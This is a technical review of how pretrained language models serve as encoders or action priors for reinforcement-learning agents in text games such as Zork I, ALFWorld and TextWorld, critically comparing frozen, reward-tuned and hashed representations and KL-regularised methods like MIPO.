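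In a smaller game, Dubey and colleagues compared people with a reinforcement-learning agent that had no prior knowledge. Changing the pictures raised the number of key presses people needed from about 3,000 to 6,500. The agent needed about 4 million in both versions.

These figures come from pictures rather than text, but they help explain how meaning can be essential to a person yet irrelevant to the DRRN's final score. Each person played the game only once, so prior knowledge saved them much of the searching. The DRRN's final score is measured after 100,000 steps on one game, which give it many chances to memorise what a person would have guessed.

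### Removing familiar names from language-model agents

Recent tests on large language models are closer to the human study because these models, like people, start with prior knowledge. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) gave models the rules of 35 games and replaced the terms in the rules with other words or symbols. The models did best with the original terms. Among the replacements, random strings reduced performance least and ordinary dictionary words reduced it most, apparently because the words' everyday meanings conflicted with the rules. The human players in Dubey and colleagues' study also found misleading pictures harder than blank ones.

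In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model builds a model of its environment from recorded play. Giving the environment and its objects less informative names lowered performance in every environment tested. The recorded play evidently did not make up for the information lost from the names.

A prior can also influence choices when it contains no useful information. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) studies this with a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payouts. The researchers found that adding a scenario and option names unrelated to the payouts biased the models' exploration. A hash agent could neither have this bias nor benefit from informative names.

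These tests change the names for a model that has not trained on the task, and the outcome can be very different when the names change after training. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the actions in 16 environments with either synonyms or meaningless symbols. They kept a full description of what each action does, so an agent could still work out how to act. They tested models before and after fine-tuning on recordings of a stronger model's successful play.

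One of the environments was ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks.

| Gemma 3 12B in ALFWorld | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 22.5% | 25% | 27% |
| After fine-tuning | 46% | 31.5% | 13% |

Before fine-tuning, the model coped with both kinds of renaming, so it must have been able to use the descriptions. Fine-tuning doubled its success rate with the original names but made it depend on them. With symbols, it did worse than before fine-tuning. Its success rate also fell with synonyms, which suggests that it wasn't relying on the meaning of the action names, since synonyms should have caused it little trouble. The scores alone can't show whether fine-tuning erased the ability to follow descriptions or only taught the model a stronger habit of relying on the original names.

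The drop in performance varied widely. A fine-tuned Qwen3 8B model did about as well with new names as with the old ones in BabyAI, another of the environments, but in WebShop, a simulated online shop, AgentLM-14B fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms and to 3.1 with symbols. These tests changed the names after training, whereas the agent in the 2021 hash experiment trained on the codes from the start. A hash agent would also fail if someone changed its codes after training.

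Gu and colleagues trained their models by imitation, but training with reward can create the same dependence. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used reward to train the language model Flan-T5 on simple tasks such as going to an object or picking it up. Its success rate rose from 0.11 to 0.89. The rate stayed at 0.88 when the researchers used invented nouns and adjectives, but fell to 0.12 when they replaced the actions with synonyms, slightly below the 0.15 for random choice. The agent may have handled the invented words by matching an object's name in the goal with the same name in the observation, without knowing what it meant. When the actions were renamed, the commands it had learned to use were no longer available.

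Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, explain why reward does not prevent agents from relying on familiar names. During training, an agent that recognises familiar names makes the same choices and earns the same reward as one that reads the descriptions. The objective therefore does not favour the agent that reads the descriptions, although only that agent will cope when the names change.

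One remedy is to replace tool names with neutral labels such as "function_01" and show the agent two versions of each task. The second version relabels and reorders the tools and adds an inferior near-copy of each. A KL penalty then discourages the agent from giving equivalent tools different probabilities in the two versions. In a test on calling software functions, unfamiliar changes to the interface reduced a trained agent's accuracy by nearly 25%, and the method recovered 10.5%. The penalty compares the agent's own choices across the two versions, so it does not hold the agent to the choices that the language model favoured before training.

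## Frozen and reward-tuned language-model encoders

Unlike the agents in the original hashing experiment, an agent whose encoder is a pretrained language model starts with some knowledge of language. Its designer has to decide whether to freeze the language model's weights or let reward training change them.

### DistilBERT in the DRRN

In *Pre-trained Language Models as Prior Knowledge for Playing Text-based Games*, Singh, Singh and Modi (2022) gave the DRRN a DistilBERT encoder, a smaller and faster version of BERT pretrained on Wikipedia articles and books. They continued the pretraining on about 217,000 observation-command pairs from the ClubFloyd transcripts, leaving out the games they planned to test on. They hid words in the observation and the command together, so DistilBERT could learn which commands people type in which scenes, as well as the general style of text games.

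During play, DistilBERT converts each token of the latest message, the room description, the inventory and each command on Jericho's admissible list into a vector. Four GRUs summarise these vectors, and a small network turns the summaries into a Q-value. According to the full 2021 paper, the researchers used a single copy of DistilBERT and did not tune it further for any game, so its weights were frozen during reinforcement learning. The GRUs did learn from reward, so their summaries could still change.

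The agent scored 44.7 in *Zork I* and averaged 15.7% over 14 games, compared with 10.2% for the DRRN. It had the best score of the agents compared in four games: *Zork I*, *Inhumane*, *Snacktime* and *Jewel*. Zhang and Long still used it as a baseline in 2025, alongside Qwen2.5 and GPT models.

However, Singh and colleagues ran only their own agent and copied the other scores from earlier papers. Those agents had trained for different numbers of steps, and some, such as CALM, had no list of admissible actions. Nearly all of the DistilBERT agent's 5.6-point lead over the DRRN comes from *Inhumane* and *Snacktime*, where the DRRN's copied score is zero. Over the other 12 games, the DistilBERT agent averages 12.0% and the DRRN 11.8%.

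The DRRN's zeros in *Inhumane* and *Snacktime* both look out of date. A plain DRRN scored 21.1 in *Inhumane* in the hashing study's rerun. For *Snacktime*, the averages in the self-imitation study by Shi, Xu and colleagues imply a DRRN score of about 20, the same as the DistilBERT agent's. Replacing the zeros with these scores raises the DRRN's 14-game average to 14.7%, one percentage point below the DistilBERT agent's.

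Six of the 14 games also appear in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, so the DistilBERT agent can be compared with more recent runs of the DRRN and its variants.

| Encoder | Six games | Without *Inhumane* | *Zork I* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen DistilBERT with GRUs | 21.1% | 18.1% | 44.7 |
| Hash codes | 19.4% | 18.4% | 35.5 |
| GRUs with inverse dynamics | 18.9% | 18.3% | 43.1 |
| Ordinary GRUs | 18.5% | 17.5% | 39.4 |

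DistilBERT's lead over hash codes comes entirely from *Inhumane*. The comparison is also imperfect because the DistilBERT agent trained for 50,000 steps, half as many as the others, and ran only twice per game. It may therefore have learned faster, but its final scores are weak evidence that knowledge of language helped it score higher.

### What the transcripts added

Singh and colleagues also tested DistilBERT without the transcript training. Its score in *Zork I* fell from 44.7 to 34.7, about the same as the hash version's 35.5, so general pretraining alone gave no visible advantage in this game. The transcripts helped, perhaps by teaching DistilBERT the vocabulary of text games, the habits of their players, or both.

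A second test used the template-filling agent TDQN, which scored 10.4 in *Zork I* with the transcript-trained DistilBERT and 9.9 with the ordinary one. The copied score for TDQN without DistilBERT is also 9.9. This agrees with the theory, since an encoder does not suggest commands.

Singh and colleagues attribute the higher DRRN score to the agent taking the jewelled egg early and turning on the lantern as soon as the trap door closes behind it. In the dark, a monster called a grue is likely to eat the player. The usual route earns 10 points for the kitchen, 25 for the cellar and 4 for a painting, a total of 39. The egg can add 5 points for taking it and 5 more for placing it in the trophy case.

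They attribute both habits to knowledge from the language model, since turning on the lantern earns no points. But the agent can also learn these habits from reward. Taking the egg earns points immediately, and the temporal-difference loss can propagate the painting's value back to turning on the lantern. The researchers examined episodes from late in training, after the agent had many chances to learn this. The agent's Q-values just before it first survived the cellar would be better evidence. If "turn on lantern" already had a high value then, the encoder must have helped the agent generalise from other situations.

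They also tested the *Zork I* agents in *Zork III* without further training. Over 300 episodes, the DistilBERT agent averaged 0.06 points out of 7 and the ordinary DRRN 0.007. The ratio is large, but the totals are only about 18 and 2 points. Freezing the language model preserved its knowledge of words, but the value network on top had learned what to do in *Zork I*.

### Familiar and unfamiliar objects

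Gruppi and colleagues, in *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran a more controlled comparison, changing only the agent's encoder. One set of tests used TextWorld Commonsense, a collection of generated games about tidying a house. The game lists plausible commands, and the agent earns points for putting objects where they belong. In one example, a kitchen contains a dishwasher, a closed cutlery drawer and a dirty whisk on a chair.

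Easy games have one object to put away, medium games two or three, and hard games six or seven. According to the main text, the agents trained for 100 episodes of at most 50 steps, with five runs. The appendix gives 500 episodes of at most 100 steps, with three runs, but the reported averages never exceed 50 moves, which fits the main text better.

The hash encoder works as in the earlier experiment. GloVe, like word2vec, gives each word a fixed vector, and a GRU combines the vectors. ALBERT and RoBERTa are variants of BERT, so their word vectors depend on the surrounding text. Both are frozen here. Each cell in the table below gives the normalised score with objects seen in training, then with unseen objects.

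| Encoder | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | 0.31 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.15 | 0.22 / 0.09 |
| GloVe | 0.83 / 0.50 | 0.58 / 0.43 | 0.35 / 0.26 |
| Frozen ALBERT | 0.96 / 0.64 | 0.66 / 0.65 | 0.41 / 0.16 |
| Frozen RoBERTa | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.19 |
| Ordinary DRRN | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.30 / 0.20 |

The medium games fit the theory well. Frozen RoBERTa beats the hash codes by only 0.12 with familiar objects but by 0.38 with unfamiliar ones. An agent can learn by trial that a familiar whisk belongs in the dishwasher, but it has had no practice with a new object.

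Part of the gap with unfamiliar objects is inevitable, because a single new word changes the whole hash code. GloVe and the ordinary DRRN are therefore better comparisons, and they weaken the case for the newer language models. In the medium games with unfamiliar objects, the DRRN scored 0.55, about the same as RoBERTa. XLNet, another frozen language model, scored 0.42, about the same as GloVe.

In the hard games with unfamiliar objects, the four frozen language models that Gruppi and colleagues tested scored between 0.14 and 0.19, below both GloVe and the DRRN. Their claim that frozen language models consistently perform better is therefore too strong. Across all three difficulties with unfamiliar objects, RoBERTa averaged 0.54 and the DRRN 0.51. BiKE + CBR, an agent that combines commonsense facts with a memory of past cases, averaged 0.67. Knowledge of where household objects belong seems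 to help more when the agent receives it as explicit facts than when it must extract it from a language model's vectors.

### Tuning the encoder on reward

Gruppi and colleagues then fine-tuned ALBERT and RoBERTa on the reward signal. In TextWorld Commonsense, agents with fine-tuned encoders scored much lower during training than agents with frozen ones. The same happened in Jericho, where each agent trained for 100,000 steps and chose from a list of commands. The averages below are based on the paper's score for each game and the game's maximum score.

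| Encoder | 12 games | Without *Detective* and *Dragon* | *Zork I* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen RoBERTa | 21.9% | 13.8% | 26.9 |
| Frozen ALBERT | 18.6% | 13.9% | 28.6 |
| Hash codes | 10.8% | 12.8% | 24.0 |
| Reward-tuned ALBERT | 7.2% | 8.0% | 4.2 |
| Reward-tuned RoBERTa | 7.0% | 8.9% | 3.9 |

Tuned RoBERTa scored lower than frozen RoBERTa in every game except *Ludicorp*. The benefit of a frozen language model over hash codes, by contrast, comes almost entirely from *Detective* and *Dragon*. Over the other ten games, the difference is about one percentage point.

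Even the *Detective* result may be weak evidence that semantic information helps. Frozen RoBERTa scored 290 on that game and the hash version scored 99.5, but the hash version of the DRRN in the 2021 experiment also scored 290. Across the same 12 games, that hash agent averaged 25%, more than frozen RoBERTa does here. The rest of the agent evidently matters at least as much as the encoder. *Dragon* is better evidence for the language model, because frozen RoBERTa scored 11 and the hash agents in both studies scored below zero.

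The researchers also combined frozen and tuned language models with CALM. The frozen combination averaged 17.2% over the 12 games, compared with 14.9% for the standard CALM agent and 7.6% for the tuned combination. Most of the frozen model's 2.3-point gain over standard CALM again comes from *Dragon*. This comparison is close to the missing experiment described earlier, which would test whether the value network needs to represent word meanings when GPT-2 supplies the commands, but it doesn't include a version with hash codes.

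### How "bloody axe" came to resemble "kitchen"

Gruppi and colleagues attribute the low scores to semantic degeneration, the loss of word meaning during reward training. They illustrate it by plotting RoBERTa's word vectors before and after training on *Zork I*. After training, "bloody axe" has moved towards "kitchen". They say that both terms appear in a sequence early in the game and occur together in a state that earns a reward. "Egg" and "nest" have also moved away from "chicken", a word the game never uses.

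A small calculation shows how reward could bring unrelated terms together. In the simplified value network from the theory section, Q(v) = w · v, and an error δ changes the weights w by η · δ · v. If the encoder can learn too, the vector itself also changes, by

Δv = η · δ · w

The change is along w, whatever the text means. Suppose the vectors for two unrelated texts have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other and to w. If the agent has underestimated the value of both texts, it moves both vectors in the same direction. After each has moved a distance c, their cosine similarity is c²/(1 + c²), which rises from 0 at the start to 0.5 at c = 1 and 0.8 at c = 2. The vectors become similar because both texts lead to points in the game.

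This similarity can be useful within *Zork I* because it groups situations of similar value, but it becomes a problem when another game mentions a kitchen without an axe. Real language models share weights between words, so their vectors don't move as independently as in this calculation, but the temporal-difference loss still changes them in the same kind of way.

The plots are weak evidence that this happened on a large scale. They show only 11 words and use t-SNE, which reduces vectors with hundreds of coordinates to two dimensions. t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours together, but it distorts longer distances and can arrange the same points differently in separate plots. Comparing the cosine similarities of many word pairs in the original space would be more reliable. Testing how well RoBERTa still fills in missing words would measure the loss of general knowledge more directly.

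### Lost meaning or moving inputs

Even if tuning erases meaning, the agent may score badly for another reason. Gruppi and colleagues themselves note that the vector for the same observation changes as training continues, so what the value network learned about the old vector may no longer apply.

Suppose the value network has learned that moving the rug is worth 4.5. If the encoder then applies the same rotation to every vector, the angles between them don't change. "Lamp" is still as close to "lantern", so the encoder has lost no meaning. But if the old and new vectors for the rug have an overlap of 0.5, and the weights still point along the old vector, the estimate falls to 2.25 and the agent has to relearn the value. Hash codes, by contrast, never change but carry no meaning.

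The *Zork I* scores suggest that something besides the loss of meaning harmed the tuned RoBERTa agent. It scored 3.9, while the agent using hash codes, which encode no word meanings, scored 24.0. If tuning had only erased the encoder's knowledge of words, the two agents should have scored about the same.

Moving inputs are not always so harmful, though. The ordinary DRRN's GRUs also learn from reward, so its vectors move throughout training, yet it outscored the hash version in *Zork I* in the 2021 experiment. The DistilBERT agent also has GRUs that learn from reward. If instability is the cause, its effect probably depends on how far and fast the vectors move. A step size that suits a small new network may be far too large for a pretrained language model.

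Another possibility is that the tuned encoder gave nearly the same vector to many different texts, which would leave the agent unable to tell situations apart. Hash codes almost never have this problem. It also differs from losing the meaning of words, since an encoder could confuse "lamp" with "troll" and still give every room its own vector, or it could keep sensible relationships between words but give two long room descriptions nearly the same vector.

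Three further tests could help separate these explanations:

- Freeze the tuned encoder after training and train a new value network on the same game. If the score rises to the level of the hash agent, the moving inputs were the main problem.
- Measure the distances between the tuned vectors for different observations. If most are close to zero, the encoder has lost the ability to distinguish situations.
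- Tune RoBERTa again with a much smaller step size. If it keeps its knowledge and learns the game, tuning on reward need not cause degeneration.

Comparing hash codes with a frozen language model measures the value of meaning better than comparing frozen and tuned models, because both sets of vectors stay fixed. However, a frozen language model also gives similar vectors to sentences that share most of their words, which could help the agent even if the vectors didn't capture what the words mean. An agent using a frozen RoBERTa with random weights would be a useful third comparison, since its vectors could still reflect shared words but would contain nothing learned in pretraining.

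### Changing the wording after training

Gruppi and colleagues also trained agents on the original text and then tested them on two reworded versions of the same games. They paraphrased the text with the language model BART for one version, and for the other they replaced words with synonyms or broader terms from WordNet, a database of word relationships. The agent with frozen RoBERTa kept roughly the same score in both versions. The agent with tuned RoBERTa did worse, and the hash agent could not score in either reworded version of *Zork I*.

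The hash agent fails because of how hash codes are designed, so its failure does not measure how much understanding the task requires. An encoder that only counted words might handle many of the changes, because a paraphrased room description usually keeps some of the original nouns.

The tuned agent's decline in *Zork I* is also hard to interpret because it had learned so little of the game. An agent that had learned the original game well would allow a fairer test of how tuning affects language knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) provides such a test, although its language model chooses the actions itself instead of supplying vectors to a value network.

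The researchers used several templates to turn the same goal and observation into a prompt. An ideal agent could earn the same reward with any of them, because they carry the same information. A language model trained with one template succeeded with it but failed with others. The researchers call this *prompt overfitting*, which they define as a significantly higher expected reward with the training template than with some other template.

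The agent did learn the task, so unstable training cannot be the whole explanation. Even when reward training works, it can make the agent's success depend on a particular prompt wording. As with the renamed actions in the previous section, this dependence does not prove that the language model lost information about what the other prompts mean.

### Pretrained weights with scrambled words

*Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (Li, Puig and colleagues, 2022) tested the assumption that a higher score with a pretrained encoder is evidence that knowledge of words helps. The experiments took place in VirtualHome, a household simulator in which an agent might have to put a fork in the fridge. Most of them used imitation learning, in which the agent learns to copy an expert's actions, so the results apply only indirectly to agents that learn from reward.

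They fine-tuned GPT-2 on demonstrations from a planning program. Besides ordinary English, they tried two unnatural ways of writing the goals, observations and history. In one, they replaced each word with a number and learned vectors for the numbers from scratch. In the other, they shuffled GPT-2's vocabulary, so that an instruction to put one fork on the table became "brought wise character trees fine yet". Each word always had the same replacement, so GPT-2 could learn the code from the demonstrations. The table gives success rates on new combinations of objects and places.

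| Input | 500 demonstrations | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.2% | 26.8% | 46.0% | 58.2% |
| Numbers | 18.0% | 18.8% | 45.5% | 57.8% |
| Shuffled words | 18.6% | 27.0% | 47.2% | 58.8% |

English helped a little when demonstrations were scarce, but the advantage disappeared with more training. With English inputs and 20,000 demonstrations, the pretrained network succeeded in 58.2% of the new tasks, compared with 47.0% for the same network starting from random weights. The agent that read shuffled words also did better than the network starting from random weights, so pretraining must have supplied something besides the meanings of the input words. Li and colleagues suggest that it gave the network a general ability to process sequences and combine their parts.

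This complicates the comparison between frozen RoBERTa and hash codes. Some of RoBERTa's advantage could come from how it processes sequences rather than from word meaning, and Gruppi and colleagues' tests cannot separate the two. Shuffling RoBERTa's vocabulary would help separate them, although a frozen model could not adapt to the shuffled words as GPT-2 did.

Li and colleagues found the opposite effect when they froze GPT-2's weights. The agent's success rate fell from 58.2% to 17.0% on new tasks and from 87.6% to 51.2% on familiar kinds of tasks. In imitation learning, the target for each example is the expert's action, which stays the same throughout training. In Q-learning, the target includes the agent's own estimate of the next situation's value, so tuning the encoder changes the target as well as the prediction. This difference could explain why tuning worked well with imitation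 learning and badly with Q-learning, but the games, language models and network designs also differed.

One of their experiments did tune the language model on reward. They first trained an agent to imitate useful parts of its own attempts, then continued with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. Success on familiar kinds of tasks rose from 46.7% to 53.7%. On new combinations it went from 25.5% to 27.8%, which is within the variation between runs. Reward tuning did not reduce the agent's ability to handle new tasks here. The same network trained with PPO but without the imitation stage never completed a task.

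## Keeping the policy close to the language model's likelihoods

A KL penalty discourages the agent from departing from the language model's probabilities, which the temporal-difference loss does not do. Designers must choose how strong to make the penalty and whether to keep the language model's probabilities fixed. In MIPO (Mutual-Information Regularized Policy Optimization), Wang and colleagues (2024) let these probabilities change as the agent learns.

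### MIPO's three steps

MIPO needs a game that describes its state in two ways. In the TextWorld cooking games that Wang and colleagues used, the text x is a recipe, and a knowledge graph g lists facts about the current situation, such as a white onion being in the fridge. The policy π(a | x, g) and the Q-values depend on both. The prior p(a | x) depends only on the recipe. The agent repeats three steps:

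1. It estimates values with the penalty included. The target for Q(s, a) is r + γ · E[Q(s′, a′) − α log(π(a′ | x′, g′) / p(a′ | x′))], so a command loses value if it leads to situations where the agent has to depart from the prior.
2. It improves the policy by maximising the expected Q-value minus the penalty. The solution is the KL-regularised optimum from the theory section.
3. It refits the prior. The new p(a | x) is the average of π(a | x, g) over the graphs that the agent currently encounters together with the text x.

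Wang and colleagues prove that no step lowers the objective, which is the expected reward minus the penalty. The proof assumes exact updates, and the policy may still move back and forth between equally good alternatives.

To get the prior, the agent computes the cosine similarity between DistilBERT's vectors for the recipe and for each command, divides it by 0.04 and applies a softmax. The resulting probabilities aren't likelihoods in the usual sense. A command whose similarity is 0.1 higher than another's is e²·⁵, or about 12, times as probable. Step 3 trains only the last block of DistilBERT's network.

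### Why the penalty becomes mutual information

Let m(a | x) be the agent's average policy for a given recipe. The logarithm in the penalty then splits into two parts:

log(π / p) = log(π / m) + log(m / p)

Averaged over play, the first part is the mutual information between the action and the graph, given the text. It measures how much the agent's choice depends on the graph once the recipe is known. The second part averages to KL(m ‖ p), the distance between the agent's average behaviour and the prior. Step 3 sets p equal to m, so the second part becomes zero and only the mutual information remains.

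Suppose a recipe calls for sliced onion. Half the time the onion is in the fridge, and the agent takes it with probability 0.9 and tries to slice it with probability 0.1. The other half of the time the agent already holds the onion, and the probabilities are reversed. If the language model assigns probability 0.8 to slicing and 0.2 to taking in both situations, the average penalty is 0.59α. The agent chooses each command with probability 0.5 on average, so refitting the prior to those averages reduces the penalty to 0.37α.

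The remaining 0.37α is a penalty for using the graph, which the agent can hardly avoid when cooking. Wang and colleagues interpret the objective as favoring, among policies that earn the same reward, those that depend less on the graph. They also lower α during training, from 0.5 to between 0.1 and 0.25 depending on the game's difficulty. In this example, lowering it to 0.1 reduces the penalty from 0.18 to 0.04 points per step.

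Refitting removes the only part of the penalty that involves the language model's original preferences. After the first refit, the prior learns from the reward-trained policy. The living room in *Zork I* shows how quickly this can matter. If the text determines the whole state, the Q-values stay at 1 for "move rug" and 0 for the other two commands, and α = 1, then the refitted prior equals the policy and each round multiplies the weight of "move rug" by e. The command's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.13, 0.28 and 0.51 in three rounds and reaches 0.89 after five. A fixed prior gives the same 0.89 at α = 0.2, so five rounds of refitting have the same effect as a penalty one fifth as strong.

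The language model's original preference between two actions survives when their Q-values are equal. "Open door" remains 2.8 times as likely as "take lamp" because every round multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. When Q-values differ, the language model provides only a starting point, though this can still matter a great deal if it leads the agent to its first rewards.

### Fixed and adapted priors in the kitchen

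Wang and colleagues tested MIPO on four levels of cooking games, each with 100 games for training and 20 for testing. They compared it with GATA, an agent that learns Q-values from the graph and the text without a pretrained language model. Two other agents added to GATA a hard filter that removes commands to which DistilBERT assigns a low probability. One agent's filter stays fixed, and the other's learns from the agent's best past games, as in the self-imitation method of Shi, Xu and colleagues. The table gives average points in the training games over three runs.

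| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT's prior alone | 1.02 | 1.45 | 0.47 | 2.15 |
| GATA, no language model | 3.29 | 1.85 | 1.68 | 2.46 |
| GATA with fixed filter | 2.94 | 1.77 | 0.99 | 2.59 |
| GATA with updated filter | 2.95 | 1.79 | 1.99 | 2.43 |
| MIPO | 3.53 | 1.94 | 2.57 | 2.95 |

The fixed filter did worse than using no language model at three of the four levels. MIPO scored highest at all four levels and in the test games. Wang and colleagues make no claim about generalisation, though, because MIPO may just have learned the training games better.

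In a test meant to isolate the effect of refitting DistilBERT, MIPO did worse at every level when DistilBERT was frozen. The gap was largest at level 3, where DistilBERT's own choices were poorest. This supports the claim that a prior needs to adapt when it fits the game badly. The results appear as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

It is less clear whether MIPO needs the language model's pretrained knowledge at all. Its lead over GATA is also largest at level 3, which is odd if the lead comes from DistilBERT's pretraining. When GPT-2 replaced DistilBERT at that level, the fixed filter's score fell from 0.99 to 0.12, but MIPO's fell only from 2.57 to 2.44. This suggests that MIPO may not need that knowledge, though GPT-2 may just be a poor match for the filter's threshold. MIPO also differs from GATA in having a separate policy network, which could explain some of its lead.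 Starting MIPO from a prior with random weights, and refitting it as usual, would show how much the pretraining contributes.

One baseline shows that a prior can also outweigh reward. It trains GATA normally, then multiplies each Q-value by DistilBERT's similarity score when choosing a command. At level 1, this cut GATA's score from 3.29 to 0.08. Multiplying gives small differences in similarity a large effect. If the right command has a Q-value of 2.2 and a similarity of 0.80, and a wrong one has 2.0 and 0.90, the wrong one scores higher, at 1.80 to 1.76. GATA could not learn to correct such choices because the multiplication came after training.

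The same multiplication helped in VirtualHome, the household simulator, where the text is a direct instruction, such as to put a certain glass on a certain cabinet. With one instruction, it raised GATA's score from 5.1 to 11.2. MIPO scored 18.5, though with a standard deviation of 6.4 over three runs. With two instructions, MIPO scored 19.4 and GATA scored 9.7. Wang and colleagues did not report results for a frozen prior in VirtualHome.

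The glass example shows why a soft preference can work better than a filter. DistilBERT assigned a similarity of 0.90 to walking to the right cabinet, 0.89 to walking to various wrong ones, and only 0.80 to walking to the glass, which the agent has to do first. A filter that keeps the glass therefore also keeps all the wrong cabinets. Under MIPO's softmax, walking to the right cabinet starts out 12 times as likely as walking to the glass, but at α = 0.1, a Q-value advantage of 0.25 for the glass makes the two equally likely.

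### Control as inference

Yan and colleagues arrive at the KL penalty from probability theory. They imagine that every game ends in either success or failure, and that the probability of success grows exponentially with the total reward:

p(success | game) ∝ exp(Σ γᵗ rₜ / α)

The language model supplies the prior probability of each action. Choosing an action then becomes a problem of inference: given that the game will end in success, which action did the agent probably take? By Bayes' rule,

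p(a | s, success) ∝ p(success | s, a) · p(a | s)

If exp(Q(s, a)/α) stands in for the probability of success, the result is the KL-regularised optimum again.

The penalty itself comes from a lower bound. For any distribution q over whole games,

log p(success) ≥ E_q[log p(success | game)] − KL(q ‖ p)

Yan and colleagues let q and p differ only in how the player acts, so the game's transition probabilities cancel out of the KL term and leave a penalty on the player's choice at each step. Multiplying by α gives the reward minus α times the penalty. The exponential is an assumption chosen to produce this objective, so the derivation explains what the penalty means but is not evidence that it improves scores.

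The derivation leads to two kinds of agent. One trains a policy with the penalty in its objective. The other, DQN-Prior, is the sampling agent from the theory section. Here it samples five commands per step and divides their Q-values by α before the softmax. Its Q-learning update also uses only sampled commands to compute the value of the next situation.

In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, α was 0.01. The only reward is 1 for finishing the task, yet a difference of just 0.05 between the Q-values of two sampled commands makes the higher-valued one e⁵, or about 148, times as likely to be chosen. Once the agent has learned clear differences in value, the language model influences play almost entirely through which commands are among the five sampled. Its soft preference then acts almost like a hard limit on the agent's choices, although the agent samples a new set of commands at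 every step.

How the agent obtains the samples also matters. It lets Qwen-1.5 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, write freely and then maps the output to a valid action by simple rules. This method succeeded in 19% of the tasks that involve picking up and placing an object, while an alternative that scored every valid action by its likelihood succeeded in none. However, the formula for the alternative takes the exponential of each probability rather than the probability itself. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the agent can then be at most e (about 2.7) times as likely to choose the most likely action as an absurd one. If the code matches the formula, the 0% reflects nearly random choice and is little evidence about the usefulness of the model's likelihoods.

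### Sample savings and model size

Yan and colleagues tested their agents on two kinds of ALFWorld task, with up to 50 valid actions per step; on a text version of the cooking game Overcooked, with up to 8; and on Frozen Lake, a small grid with 4. In online training, DQN-Prior learned faster than ordinary Q-learning in all three environments. Ordinary Q-learning made little progress in ALFWorld because it rarely completed a task by chance. DQN-Prior also succeeded in Frozen Lake and in making a salad in Overcooked, two tasks the language model could not solve by itself.

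The paper's headline saving of over 90% in samples comes from offline training on the salad task. In offline training, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded moves and can't try anything new. The standard method is conservative Q-learning (CQL), which holds down the values of actions that the recordings don't support. With about 1,000 recorded moves, CQL-Prior earned a reward of 1.01. Ordinary CQL earned 0.32 with anywhere from 1,000 to 12,000 moves, which means it chopped vegetables but did not deliver the salad.

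With 24,000 moves, however, ordinary CQL earned 1.33, close to the maximum of 1.4 and above CQL-Prior's best of 1.19 with 4,000 moves. Yan and colleagues did not run CQL-Prior on the larger sets, so the prior's effect on the final score is unknown. Learning only to copy the recorded moves also worked fairly well, earning 0.57 with 1,000 moves and 0.91 with 4,000. The saving in data is large, but it applies to one task, and querying a model with 14 billion parameters takes extra computation.

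To study the effect of model size, they trained the Q-network once, with proposals from Qwen-1.5 7B, and then replaced the model that makes the proposals. The table shows the online version's success rates on ALFWorld, first for tasks seen in training and then for unseen tasks.

| Proposing model | One proposal, no Q-values | Five proposals with Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 0% / 0% | 35% / 8% |
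| Qwen-1.5 7B | 19% / 4% | 62% / 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4% / 13% | 62% / 42% |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 19% / 16% | 65% / 54% |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 35% / 33% | 77% / 50% |

The Q-network improved every model, including on unseen tasks, so it learned more from reward than memorised solutions. Larger models mostly did better, but most of the gain came between 4 and 7 billion parameters. The 14B model's lead over the 32B model amounts to one task out of only 26 unseen tasks. The design also can't show whether a larger model would help during training, when its proposals would determine what the agent experiences.

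With Qwen-1.5 7B on seen tasks, the success rate rose from 62% with lists of five proposals to 77% with ten, then fell to 65% with fifteen. Yan and colleagues suggest that a longer list is more likely to contain the best action but also adds actions whose values the network never learned.

### Tree search and the fading prior

In MC-DML, Shi and colleagues' planning agent for Jericho games, the language model's influence fades during the search. The agent adds a bonus of C · p(a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) to each command's Q-value, where p(a) is the language model's probability for the command, N(s) is the number of visits to the situation, and N(s, a) is the number of times the command has been tried there.

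GPT-3.5 supplies the prior by choosing from a numbered list of valid commands. The agent takes the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely answers, assigns −10 to any command not among them, divides all the values by 5 and applies a softmax. A command that GPT-3.5 gives a probability near 1 therefore gets only about e², or 7.4, times the prior of a command outside the top 20, so the search can still try any command on the list.

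Shi and colleagues report one search in the *Zork I* living room, where the player needs the lantern before going down through the trap door. The search ran 350 simulations over seven commands, with C = 50. "Take lantern" had a prior of 0.22. If the search had never tried it, its final bonus would have been 50 × 0.22 × √350, or about 206. After 252 trials, the bonus was 0.8 and the Q-value was 14.3, so the command's estimated value depended almost entirely on simulated reward.

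The paper's pseudocode gives a different version of the rule, with the square root over the whole fraction: C · p(a) · √(N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))). The prior then fades much more slowly. If a command gets a constant share of the visits, its bonus settles at a fixed value instead of approaching zero. For "take lantern", the bonus would be 12.9, nearly as large as the Q-value. Neither version quite fits the visit counts in the paper, since "turn on lantern" would still have had a very large bonus after its three trials. The mismatch may arise because GPT-3.5's probabilities change during the search as it receives notes on failed simulations.

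In both versions, the agent finally types the command with the highest Q-value. The prior affects this choice only indirectly, through the Q-values, which average over simulated games where the prior also guides later moves. Without the notes, the Q-values were 13.0 for "open trap" and 12.7 for "take lantern", and the agent went into the dark. With notes that can include advice to find a light source first, the values were 4.4 for "open trap" and 14.3 for "take lantern".

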